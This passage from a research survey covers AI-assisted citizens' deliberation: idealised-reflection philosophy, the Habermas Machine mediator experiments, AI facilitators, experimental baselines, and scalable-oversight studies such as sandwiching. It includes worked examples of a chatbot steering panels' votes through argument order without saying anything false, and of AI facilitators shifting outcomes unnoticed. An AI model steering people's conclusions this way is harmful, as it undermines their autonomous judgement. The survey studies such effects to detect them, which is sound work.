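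Norlin replies that the objection shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible, and that whether people would care about their advisor's wishes is an empirical question. The same critic makes a related objection, that the account ties people to their current motives when they may want to become different. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those motives include people's ideals about what kind of person to be.

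Norlin also points out that her arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know. They don't rule out a more modest standard that requires people to know everything they are capable of knowing. Rosati herself refers to ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A well-run assembly could come close to meeting that standard with or without AI assistance.

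Carlsmith (2021) raises a broader doubt in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what an idealised version of her would value. The difficulty is choosing the process that produces the idealised version. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether an altruist's ideal reflection should include reading it, since she may think of it as brainwashing beforehand but will think afterwards that it opened her eyes.

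Carlsmith finds problems with three ways of deciding which process of reflection to use. Facts about the world don't single out one process, because even someone with full information must decide how to weigh conflicting intuitions. A person's present opinions about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. Asking which process her idealised self would choose is circular, like using the best voting system to choose a voting system. Her endorsing the process afterwards doesn't help much either, since a skilled brainwasher could also produce that endorsement. For the same reason, if members of an AI-assisted panel say they are glad of the chatbot's help, that doesn't show it helped them well.

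He does not conclude that every process is as good as any other. None of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, and he thinks a person can reasonably pay attention to conclusions that many versions of her reflection share. He also discusses one possible sign of illegitimate persuasion, which is that the method would have worked whatever its message. This sign is imperfect, because people also become attached to whatever town they grow up in.

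Two commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* disagreed about whether a process that people endorse could still reach the wrong values. One compared reflection to finding the prime factors of a huge number. After about a hundred years using the best available method, a person might have found only the factors 2 and 7, and a hypnotist might then convince her that the number is 2 × 2. Her conclusion would be false however she felt about it. The other replied that a number's factors don't depend on how anyone looks for them, but on some views of ethics the outcome of reflection is itself the goal, so there is no independent answer that it could fail to match.

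People still have to decide how to reflect. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, shows how many decisions this involves by imagining a comfortable house with unlimited time, virtual reality experiments, and a superintelligent AI adviser that tries not to favour any values. The person in the house must still choose what to read first, and whether to be alone, which could make her lonely, or invite friends, whose opinions may sway her. With no urgent problems outside, she may also feel less need to devote herself to a cause than she would in ordinary life. Gloor also doubts that the adviser could be completely neutral, because it has to phrase its answers somehow.

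He distinguishes people who protect some convictions throughout the process from people who keep nearly everything open, and thinks neither strategy is best for everyone. Someone very unsure of her values has a lot to gain from an open process, while someone with firm convictions risks losing things she has good reason to care about. If he is right, thinking with AI and thinking without it are two of many ways to reflect, and there is no special reason to treat either as showing what people really value.

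### How the order of two arguments can decide a vote

People can reflect on the same honest arguments and reach different conclusions. Suppose two AI-free panels start out undecided about assisted dying. Each will hear a patient who wants the right to choose and a disability campaigner who fears that vulnerable people will feel pressure to die. A panel's opinion is a number, positive if its members favour changing the law and negative if they oppose it. Heard alone, the patient's testimony would raise an undecided panel's number by 4 and the campaigner's would lower it by 3. Once the members lean one way, they give half weight to an argument for the other side.

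The first panel hears the patient and moves to +4. The campaigner then moves it down by 1.5 instead of 3, so it ends at +2.5 and votes to change the law. The second panel hears the campaigner first and moves to −3. The patient then moves it up by 2 instead of 4, so it ends at −1 and votes against the change. With equal weights, both panels would have ended at +1.

Giving half weight to the later argument would probably be a mistake if the panels were estimating a fact, such as how many patients change their minds. It's less clearly a mistake when they are deciding what matters. Members who hear the patient first may come to see the question as one of personal freedom, and then take the campaigner's warning as a reason for stronger safeguards. Members who hear the campaigner first may see it as a question about whose lives society values, and then take the patient's story as evidence that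 care is inadequate. Neither panel has heard anything false, and each may be content with how it reached its view.

People can't always resolve this kind of difference by asking which result they would prefer later. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer to be unmarried if she marries, and married if she doesn't. Her later preferences depend on her choice, so they can't give her a stable standard. The panels may have the opposite problem, since each could come to prefer the answer it already gave.

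If a chatbot summarises both arguments before the witnesses arrive, always putting the patient's case first, and the witnesses add nothing new, every panel that uses it ends at +2.5. For panels without the chatbot, the organisers toss a coin to decide which witness speaks first, so about half end at +2.5 and half at −1, for an average of +0.75. The chatbot therefore raises the average by 1.75 points and leads every panel to vote for the change. It does this without saying anything false or leaving anything out, so a fact-checker who read the summaries might find nothing wrong.

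### What an imperfect baseline can show

The AI-free panels in this example are not pure, because their opinions depend on a coin toss, and their average of +0.75 is wrong if equal weighing gives the right answer. They still give an accurate estimate of how much the chatbot moved opinion, just as a placebo group of sick people can show what a drug does.

The experimental contrast is therefore the easiest to defend against the critic's objection. Both sets of panels have language, schooling, facilitators and the same two arguments, so those influences can't explain a consistent difference between them. The organisers need to give every panel the same support apart from the chatbot, but they don't need to know what anyone would think in a natural state or where ideal reflection would end.

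The result will also depend on what the panels have in common, such as their briefing. A chatbot may change little when the briefing is excellent and a great deal when it is poor, so the same chatbot could have quite different effects in two cities. The organisers are measuring the effect of adding a particular AI to a particular kind of human deliberation. They can learn what the assistance changed in that setting, but not what people would think on their own.

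## Experiments comparing AI mediators with human mediators

Research on AI mediators largely starts from the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The experiments mainly tested whether groups would prefer the machine's statements to a human mediator's, and whether its mediation would leave groups less divided. They only partly show whether groups with an AI reach different conclusions from groups without one.

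### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The system is a caucus mediator, which means that it deals with each person privately. Members of a group never talk to one another. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion with reasons, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
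3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, given what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system runs this simulated election several times, and the members rank the winners. The same rule then turns their real rankings into the group's initial statement.
5. Each member privately criticises the initial statement. The system uses the opinions, the initial statement and the critiques to draft and select revised statements.
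6. Members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the initial statement.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, keeps near-duplicates from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members want to lower the voting age, and the candidates are three nearly identical statements in favour and one against. If each member could vote for only one statement, and the three supporters each chose a different version, the statement against would win with two votes. The Schulze method instead compares statements in pairs. Each statement in favour beats the one against three to two, so a statement in favour wins.

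Members never see most of the candidate statements. They rank only the winners of an election based on a model's predictions of their votes, so a poor prediction could eliminate a statement they would have liked better.

### Preference for the machine's statements

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher in quality.

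The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but members still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. These raters saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

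The margin is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals and had no critique stage. In the main experiments, members preferred the machine's revised statement to its initial one about two-thirds of the time. To test whether they preferred it only because they had put in more work by then, the researchers ran a further experiment with 50 groups. Members wrote critiques, then ranked statements that took the critiques into account above statements that didn't. Human mediators might improve their drafts in the same way if they received critiques.

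Every group saw both statements, which is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants a baseline. No group worked only with a human mediator, so the experiment can't show whether human and AI mediation lead groups to different conclusions. Members could prefer the machine's wording of a conclusion the human mediator had also reached, or prefer a statement because it is more agreeable, whether or not it answers the question better.

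### Agreement with and without a mediator

The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. If a group of five splits four to one, the gap is 60 points, and it grows by 40 if the dissenter joins the majority. After mediation by the machine, the gap grew by about eight points on average, equivalent to one such switch for every five questions that groups discussed. In one of the three cohorts, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

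Another 372 people, in 75 groups, had no mediator. They read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement, and their agreement did not rise. So reading others' opinions was not enough to produce the convergence. But the participants couldn't reply to one another, so this exercise is a poor substitute for a live discussion, especially one with a skilled facilitator.

The convergence may also come from mediation in general. In an exploratory analysis of the human-mediator experiment, groups converged similarly in rounds where they preferred the human's statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation itself may be responsible. The evidence is weak because these were rounds in which the human did well, and members had also read the machine's statement. Still, it shows the risk of comparing an AI mediator with no mediator, since any difference could come from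 having a mediator.

### What happened to minority views

A system designed to win broad endorsement could just write what the majority thinks. To check for this, the researchers used software that represents text as numbers to place every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised statements, so the critiques helped the minority. If the majority's opinions are at +1 on a scale and the minority's are at −1, the revision moves the average statement from +0.42 to +0.28.

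However, members' own opinions tended to move towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority side grew in 20% to 26%. Evidently, a mediator can give a minority more than its share of a statement while people in the minority still change their minds. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move significantly further towards the majority, which is evidence against repetition alone as the cause. But the experiment can't distinguish people who found the majority's reasons better from people who gave way because they had learned they were outnumbered.

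### The virtual citizens' assembly

To test whether the results would hold for a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Participants met online for an hour a week for three weeks in spring 2023 and worked through nine questions in small groups with the machine, without hearing from experts. Agreement within groups rose as it had before, and members again preferred the revised statements.

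Because every group considered the same nine questions, the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence that support also rose for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net-zero emissions. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

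The shift on asylum turned a minority into a majority, so it matters whether the AI mediator caused it. People who consider the question carefully may tend to become more sympathetic to asylum seekers, or the language model may be biased towards that side. The researchers tested the second explanation by calculating how often each group's statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. Groups with more such statements did not move significantly further towards agreement, and they concluded that bias in the model was unlikely to explain the shifts.

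This test compares machine-mediated groups only with one another, so it could miss a slight lean that the model gave to every group's statements. It would also miss bias in tone or choice of reasons that left a statement's position on the scale unchanged. A second assembly of 200 people, working through the same nine questions with human mediators, would have given much better evidence. If support for easier asylum had also reached about 51% there, the machine would be an unlikely cause of the change.

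### Objections and the 2026 reassessment

Several members of the original team revisited the system in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which reports no new experiment but discusses what the old ones left open. They organise the discussion around a trilemma described by Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, in which mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. They think AI mediation could make it easier to achieve all three, and they are frank about what could go wrong.

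Critics object that a mediator of this kind seeks too much agreement, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* warns that mediation by a language model alone could collapse a plurality of views. In the 2024 paper, the researchers replied that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ. In 2026 they added that a useful statement could report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would help the group prepare for a vote. This is a good reply to the claim that AI mediation must suppress disagreement, but it is less reassuring about this system, which selects statements by how well it expects members to like them. The 2026 paper warns that in large groups this could produce short, bland statements.

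*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* says that mediation loses legitimacy if participants can't contest how it represents them. The Habermas Machine's critique stage lets participants contest the statement, but they never see the predictions about their preferences. Tessler and colleagues consider these predictions important because the simulated election that uses them contributed most to the statements' popularity. They acknowledge that the model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and that people over 65 were underrepresented in the training sample. They propose showing participants the predicted rankings so that participants can correct mistakes.

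A further objection is that people who never meet lose the chance to build trust and learn to understand people unlike themselves, as members of a face-to-face assembly can. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation largely removes this chance, but point out that it also removes social pressure, so people may say what they really think. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is useful evidence about how the process felt, but people wouldn't report steering they hadn't noticed.

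Members could also misstate their opinions to get a result they prefer. Combining rankings limits the benefit of exaggerating how strongly one feels, but someone could still write a false opinion to change the predictions. The 2024 participants had little reason to try, because no decision depended on their statements. Tessler and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would take part in good faith when a real policy was at stake.

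The largest claims for AI mediation concern scale, which the experiments support least. The researchers tested groups of up to five, and they say human mediators are competitive at that size. No human could combine 1,000 opinions in the same way, but a human would also struggle to check whether the resulting statement reflected anything people had written. The 2026 paper suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then look for agreement among the tables in clusters of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. This would let people inspect the statements at every stage, but the experiments did not test it.

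### Facilitators in live discussions

Other experiments use AI to facilitate a live discussion, for example by encouraging quiet members to speak or by summarising what people say. Participants often rate these systems well. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Gelauff and colleagues examined Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls. Participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as discussions with a human one, on measures such as whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

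A trial by Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, comes closer to what a baseline requires, because it measured what groups decided. They assigned 281 groups of five at random to one of four arms:

- no facilitator;
- a single message encouraging members to share what they knew;
- a human facilitator, who was an ordinary participant;
- GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which sent the group a message every 90 seconds and answered when members addressed it.

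The groups had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each fact about a city counted as +1 if it was good, −1 if bad and 0 if neutral. With all the facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member received only some of the facts, and the researchers distributed them so that Myloria looked best to everyone. A group could discover that Eldoron was better only by pooling facts that few members had. Neither kind of facilitator knew any of the facts.

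The AI facilitator increased how much information members shared, mainly by drawing in the least active ones. Neither human nor AI facilitation had a significant effect on the final choice. The result may not extend to professional facilitators or to moral questions, which have no score for each answer, but it gives a reason to doubt that a better-run discussion necessarily leads to a better conclusion.

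Human facilitators differ from one another, which complicates the human arm of a trial. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), most people who judged when to intervene in online discussions usually chose not to, but a few were much readier to step in. In the same discussion, some wanted to encourage good behaviour while others wanted to correct bad behaviour. If one person facilitated every human-led group in a trial, researchers could mistake that person's habits for the effect of human facilitation. Alsobay and colleagues avoided this by adding a separate human facilitator to each of 70 groups.

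AI facilitation can also change what a group decides without a clear change in how much its members agree. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 879 people, in which groups of three divided real money among charities. Each group had three five-minute discussions. The larger study, with 675 people, compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator, and every group tried all three in random order. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but it shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points.

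A facilitator can change how much people give without bringing them closer to agreement. For example, if three people without a facilitator give a charity 30%, 35% and 40% of the money, and three people with one give it 35%, 40% and 45%, both groups are equally close to agreement, but the second gives five percentage points more on average. An evaluation that measured only agreement would miss this difference.

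Participants preferred the facilitated discussions, most often because they seemed more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitator had influenced the result. If this holds more widely, an organiser can't rule out steering just because members are satisfied.

The shifts were found in an exploratory analysis of nine charities, so chance may have produced some of the largest shifts. The study also had no human facilitator for comparison. Parisi and colleagues explain that hiring professionals for five-minute meetings would be expensive and that organisations rarely do it. This is a fair reason for the design, but the design leaves open whether a human facilitator would have shifted as much money, perhaps towards other charities.

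### Seeking consensus or adding missing views

An AI mediator's effect on a group may depend on what its designers asked it to do. Xia, Wang and colleagues examined this in *Consensus or Diversity?*, using a small 2026 experiment on group polarisation. Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way to become more extreme after talking to one another. This may happen because they hear more arguments for the side they started on, or because they adjust their views to fit in.

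The researchers compared two AI agents in online discussions of Dutch climate policy. One summarised the conversation and looked for common ground. The other looked for a view the group had not considered, using profiles the researchers had built from a national survey of more than 12,000 people. It then described a person who might hold that view and presented evidence for it. Sixteen master's students, in four groups, discussed compulsory home energy improvements and offshore wind power, with a different agent for each topic. The chat paused every two and a half minutes for the agent's message.

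With the agent that sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the agent that added missing views, most groups became more moderate. Participants also said this agent did more to bring in new arguments and made it easier to disagree with the majority.

Four groups are far too few to show a reliable difference, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The experiment also had no human-mediated or unmediated arm, so nobody knows which agent's groups ended up closer to where they would have gone without AI. Becoming more moderate isn't always an improvement, since a group may lean one way because the evidence supports that side. The experiment is most useful as a reason not to treat "AI mediation" as one intervention, since a city that tested one of these agents against an unassisted panel might get the opposite result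 with the other.

A randomised experiment in Finland may provide better evidence on deliberation with and without AI. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues ran it in spring 2026 and describe it in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*. About 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers separately varied whether AI helped students learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their views, so the effect of AI as an adviser can be distinguished from its effect as a mediator. They measured changes in knowledge, attitudes and trust, but their conference abstract gives no results.

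### People who would rather not take part

All these experiments studied people who had agreed to take part, usually for pay. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, argue that this hides a problem because real assemblies are voluntary. If the prospect of AI puts people off, a system that works well in an experiment may never help them.

A survey asked 1,850 adults, who as a group resembled the German population, to read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The descriptions randomly assigned three tasks to AI and three to people. Respondents said they were willing to take part in 47.4% of responses when people did the task and 40.0% when AI did it. They also expected lower quality when AI did the task. Among the 761 respondents who had rejected an AI-run format at least once, 45% gave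 distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

The drop was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in it, used it more or tended to attribute human qualities to it. General attitudes to technology made no detectable difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry about a new "deliberative divide", which would add to the existing problem that people with little interest in politics often stay away.

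The respondents judged short descriptions and never tried an AI-run discussion, and some might change their minds if they did. Seeing the AI and human versions side by side may also have made the contrast seem more important than it would in a real invitation. Tessler and colleagues recognise that distrust of algorithms is an obstacle, and hope that organisers can reduce it by explaining how the system works, letting people correct it and publishing comparisons with human mediators. These measures may help, but they have not been shown to bring reluctant people back.

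Reluctance to join AI-run discussions also creates a problem for a baseline, because people who volunteer for an assisted group may differ from those who volunteer for an unassisted group before either discussion begins. Suppose a city invites 1,000 people to join a panel on whether it should use AI to screen benefit claims. 400 would join whether a person or an AI ran the discussion, and another 74 would join only if a person ran it. Half of the 400 oppose the screening system, compared with 67 of the 74, who are wary of AI in general. Opponents would then make up 50% of the volunteers for an AI-run panel and 56% of the volunteers for a human-run panel, a gap that would exist even if the AI had no influence on anyone.

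Matching the panels by age, sex and education wouldn't remove this gap, because people of every background can distrust AI. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI and balance the panels on the answers. They could also hold a vote before the discussion and compare how far each panel's views shift, although people wary of AI may respond differently to the same discussion. The most reliable method is to recruit people who would accept either format and then assign them by lottery.

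Assigning people to formats by lottery can't stop them from leaving once they learn what they will be doing. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, which tested AI-guided reflection before a discussion, 1,173 of the 1,465 people recruited ended up in groups where everyone finished. Such losses do little harm if they are similar in every arm, but if people wary of AI leave the AI arm more often, the arms may no longer be comparable. If organisers admit only people who would accept either format, they exclude everyone who refuses to deliberate with AI, so the comparison can't show how AI would affect the people who trust it least.

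## Experiments with unassisted, lightly assisted and weaker-model groups

A trial with one unassisted group and one AI-assisted group can show that the assistance had an effect, but not which part of the assistance caused it. For example, people who consult a chatbot about assisted dying spend longer thinking about the subject than people who don't. The conversation itself may affect them, even if the chatbot adds nothing of substance. They may also learn facts they would otherwise have missed. The size of the effect may also depend on how capable the chatbot is.

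The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If extra thinking time caused the change, a city could give everyone more time and leave out the AI. If new facts caused it, the city should add them to the briefing. If the chatbot's skill at arguing caused it, the city has found the kind of influence a baseline is meant to detect.

### A ladder of six arms

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by adding groups that each differ from the next in as few ways as possible. In the invented example below, all participants read the same briefing on assisted dying and rate their support for a new law from 0 to 10. They then spend seven minutes in one of six ways and rate their support again.

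| Arm | What people do for seven minutes | Average rise in support | What the gap from the previous arm would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | Watch an unrelated video | 0.1 | |
| Written questions | Answer printed questions about their own view | 0.4 | The effect of thinking about the subject |
| Human facilitator | Answer the same questions from a person who follows up | 0.5 | The effect of a questioner who responds |
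| Weaker model, questions only | Answer the same questions from a small AI model | 0.5 | The effect of replacing the person with a machine |
| Strong model, questions only | Answer the same questions from a leading AI model | 0.7 | The effect of a more capable questioner |
| Strong model, arguments | Hear facts and arguments from the leading model as well | 1.6 | The effect of what the model tells people |

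Comparing all six arms shows that 0.9 points of the 1.5-point gap between the first and last appeared when the strong model began to argue, and that replacing the person with a machine made no difference. Researchers who ran only the first and last arms would find the same gap but could attribute it to any of the changes in the table.

Some of the steps still combine two changes. A human facilitator may ask better questions than a small model, and people may also respond differently to a human, so a gap of zero could result from two effects cancelling out. The last step combines information with persuasion. To separate these, researchers could give another group a checked list of the facts the strong model used. If the list alone raised support by nearly as much, the model had mostly informed people.

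The ladder also measures only how a model's ability affects its questioning, not its arguing. A strong model might be slightly better than a weak one at asking questions and far better at arguing, and detecting this would require an arm with a weak model that argues. But each extra arm requires more participants, so most experiments include only two or three.

### What a control group does instead

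Experimenters disagree about whether the control group should talk to a chatbot. In *DeliberationBench*, a quarter of the participants had a short conversation with the chatbot about travel instead of the policy. Half of the twelve topics concerned how chatbots and people interact, so using a chatbot might itself have taught participants something relevant. The travel conversation removes that effect from the comparison.

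In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and flattery in spoken conversations with AI, 164 of the 616 participants were in a control group that talked to no AI. The difference between groups would therefore include any effect of simply talking to a machine. This design suits a city that wants to know the total effect of giving its panel a chatbot, while a researcher testing whether what the chatbot said about the policy mattered could use the travel conversation as the control.

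An experiment can also compare two kinds of chatbot. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a trial in which students revised essays with one of two AI tutors, neither of which was allowed to write for them. One tutor analysed the essay's arguments and chose critical questions from a prepared pool. The other followed a single general tutoring instruction. Because every student had a chatbot, contact with one can't explain a difference between the groups, but the trial also can't show whether either tutor was better than none.

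Researchers can also divide the information step more finely. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with one of eight selections from an AI's output, such as its evidence, reasoning or verdict. Another group saw the AI argue for both verdicts. The researchers also repeated the unassisted baseline, because people's performance may vary with the time of day or week. An assembly organiser has a similar reason not to reuse last year's unassisted panel as a baseline, because its members followed different news.

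In the ladder, researchers decide what kind of help each person gets, but users of an ordinary chatbot partly decide this themselves. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) examined people who practised a board game with an AI and then played without it. Those who had explained their own reasoning and looked back at earlier moves during practice tended to play better afterwards than those who had asked for the best move. This doesn't prove that explaining helped, since stronger players may explain more.

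The researchers showed that users' wording changes the help they get. They reworded real messages while keeping the core content and the state of the game the same. Requests for the next move drew more direct answers, while questions about the previous move drew more descriptions of the board. This happened with all four models they tried. So if an assembly gives its members an unrestricted chatbot, one member may use it as a questioner and another as an advocate, and the panel's average will blend the two.

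### Reflecting with an AI before a group discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, which Haiwen Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in October 2026, compares some of the levels of assistance in a three-arm experiment. Its 1,173 participants, all in the United States, formed 391 groups of three. Each person read a neutral introduction to one policy: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work to keep Medicaid health coverage, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7, then spent seven minutes either watching an unrelated video (the control arm), reflecting with written questions, or reflecting with an AI.

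The written questions covered people's views, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The AI, a fairly small Google model called Gemma 4, covered the same topics in conversation. Everyone then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, without AI, in groups of people from the same arm.

The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences, and neither praise nor criticise anyone's position. It was also allowed to introduce a competing consideration directly, so it did slightly more than ask questions. A difference in results between the chatbot and the written questions could therefore include the effect of hearing a new argument.

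Li and colleagues measured discussion quality with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. Messages score higher when they respond to other people, give complete reasons, treat opposing arguments with respect and look for common ground. Groups in the AI arm scored higher than control groups by d = 0.31 and higher than the written-question groups by d = 0.27, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A d of 0.31 means that about 62% of the AI groups scored above the median control group.

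Written questions alone made no detectable difference to discussion quality, so extra thought probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the experiment had no human questioner, and a person who asked the same questions and followed up might have done as well as the AI.

The improvement came mainly from the 303 groups that contained both a supporter and an opponent of the policy. Li and colleagues found no effect in the 88 one-sided groups, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the mixed groups. Dropout did not differ detectably between the arms.

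The arms also differed in when people changed their minds. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of people in the AI arm changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of those with written questions and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The discussion then moved people in the video arm by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.55 in the AI arm. From start to finish, people moved by almost the same amount in every arm: 0.73 points with the AI, 0.76 with written questions and 0.79 with the video. The AI seems to have led people to do some of their rethinking before the discussion instead of during it. A survey taken only before the discussion would have shown an effect of the AI that disappeared by the end.

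The equal totals, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people, can't show this alone because they include movement in either direction. The totals would match even if everyone in one arm moved up a point and everyone in another moved down a point. Li and colleagues also found that the direction of change did not differ between arms, which is better evidence. On average, people in all three arms moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirement. This is reassuring about a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, but Li and colleagues say their results do not represent ordinary commercial chatbots.

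Gemma 4 both guided the participants and scored their discussions, so its scores might have been biased towards habits of expression that it had encouraged. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rescore every message, and the two models' group scores correlated at 0.88, but Google developed both models.

They also had three people score each message in a sample of 108. On messages that both the people and Gemma rated relevant, the two sets of total scores correlated at 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was good on how well a message justified its claims (0.74) and almost absent on respect for the groups a policy affects (0.05), partly because most messages got the same respect score. The AI arm's clearest advantage over written questions was in justification, the measure on which the human and Gemma scores agreed most closely.

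Even so, a judge that generally agrees with people can still slightly favour one arm. The advantage over the control groups was only 0.23 points on the index, and 36 human-scored messages per arm are far too few to confirm such a small difference. Human raters could settle the question by scoring a few thousand messages without knowing which arm each came from.

Researchers could also add the missing arms fairly easily. Li and colleagues used the open-source platform that *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes. It can run discussions with or without an AI mediator, and a researcher can copy an existing experiment and change one stage, for example by switching the model that asks the questions.

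### Sandwiching

Nobody can mark a group's conclusion about Medicaid as right or wrong, so the experiment measured the quality of people's discussion rather than their judgment. Scalable oversight researchers, who study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, often choose tasks with known answers. One of their designs, sandwiching, compares non-experts in a subject, similar non-experts working with an AI model, and experts.

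In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a design in which the model is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. For example, people with no medical training might try to get good medical advice out of a model without consulting a doctor or a medical book. Doctors would then judge the result. If the untrained people matched the doctors, their method would have let them use knowledge that they could not check themselves.

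An assembly trial that compares an unassisted panel with an AI-assisted one shows how far the AI moved people. Unlike a sandwiching experiment, it has no expert result to show whether the AI moved them closer to a good answer.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first small test, which is now mainly of historical interest. The test used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from specialised exams and one about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left no time to read the stories in full.

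| Percentage of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| Non-experts with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90 | 94 |

On average, people using the model did better than either the people or the model alone. But each average comes from only four people. On each task, a fifth person had outscored the model without help, with 84% on one task and 89% on the other. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because the design requires non-experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, and nobody could give an assembly that feedback.

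In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that participants were more likely to be right when they had talked to the model less, and did best when they had not talked to it at all. This suggests that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, which is a less encouraging explanation for the exam results.

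A rough calculation shows how much this could raise scores. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four choices on the rest will get about 57% right, which is what the participants scored alone. The model also got 57% right when Bowman and colleagues simply gave it the exam questions. If the person accepts the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model gets 57% of those questions right too, her score rises to about 76%. That is almost exactly what participants scored with the model, and it requires no ability to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. The calculation is too simple to prove that participants did this, and Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the story questions, where hardly anyone could have known the answer already.

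They also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model alone got 75% right, people who talked to it got 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both possible answers got 73%.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had more time to answer two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw the answer of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, with a warning that it was usually but not always right, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting all its answers.

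Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more for right answers. Many took the lack of a clear contradiction as confirmation. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

These models are old, and Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested two simple methods, not the more elaborate ones others have proposed. Still, the result gives organisers reason to doubt that letting members check a chatbot's claims can replace an unassisted panel. Members who have already heard the chatbot's answer may look for support for it.

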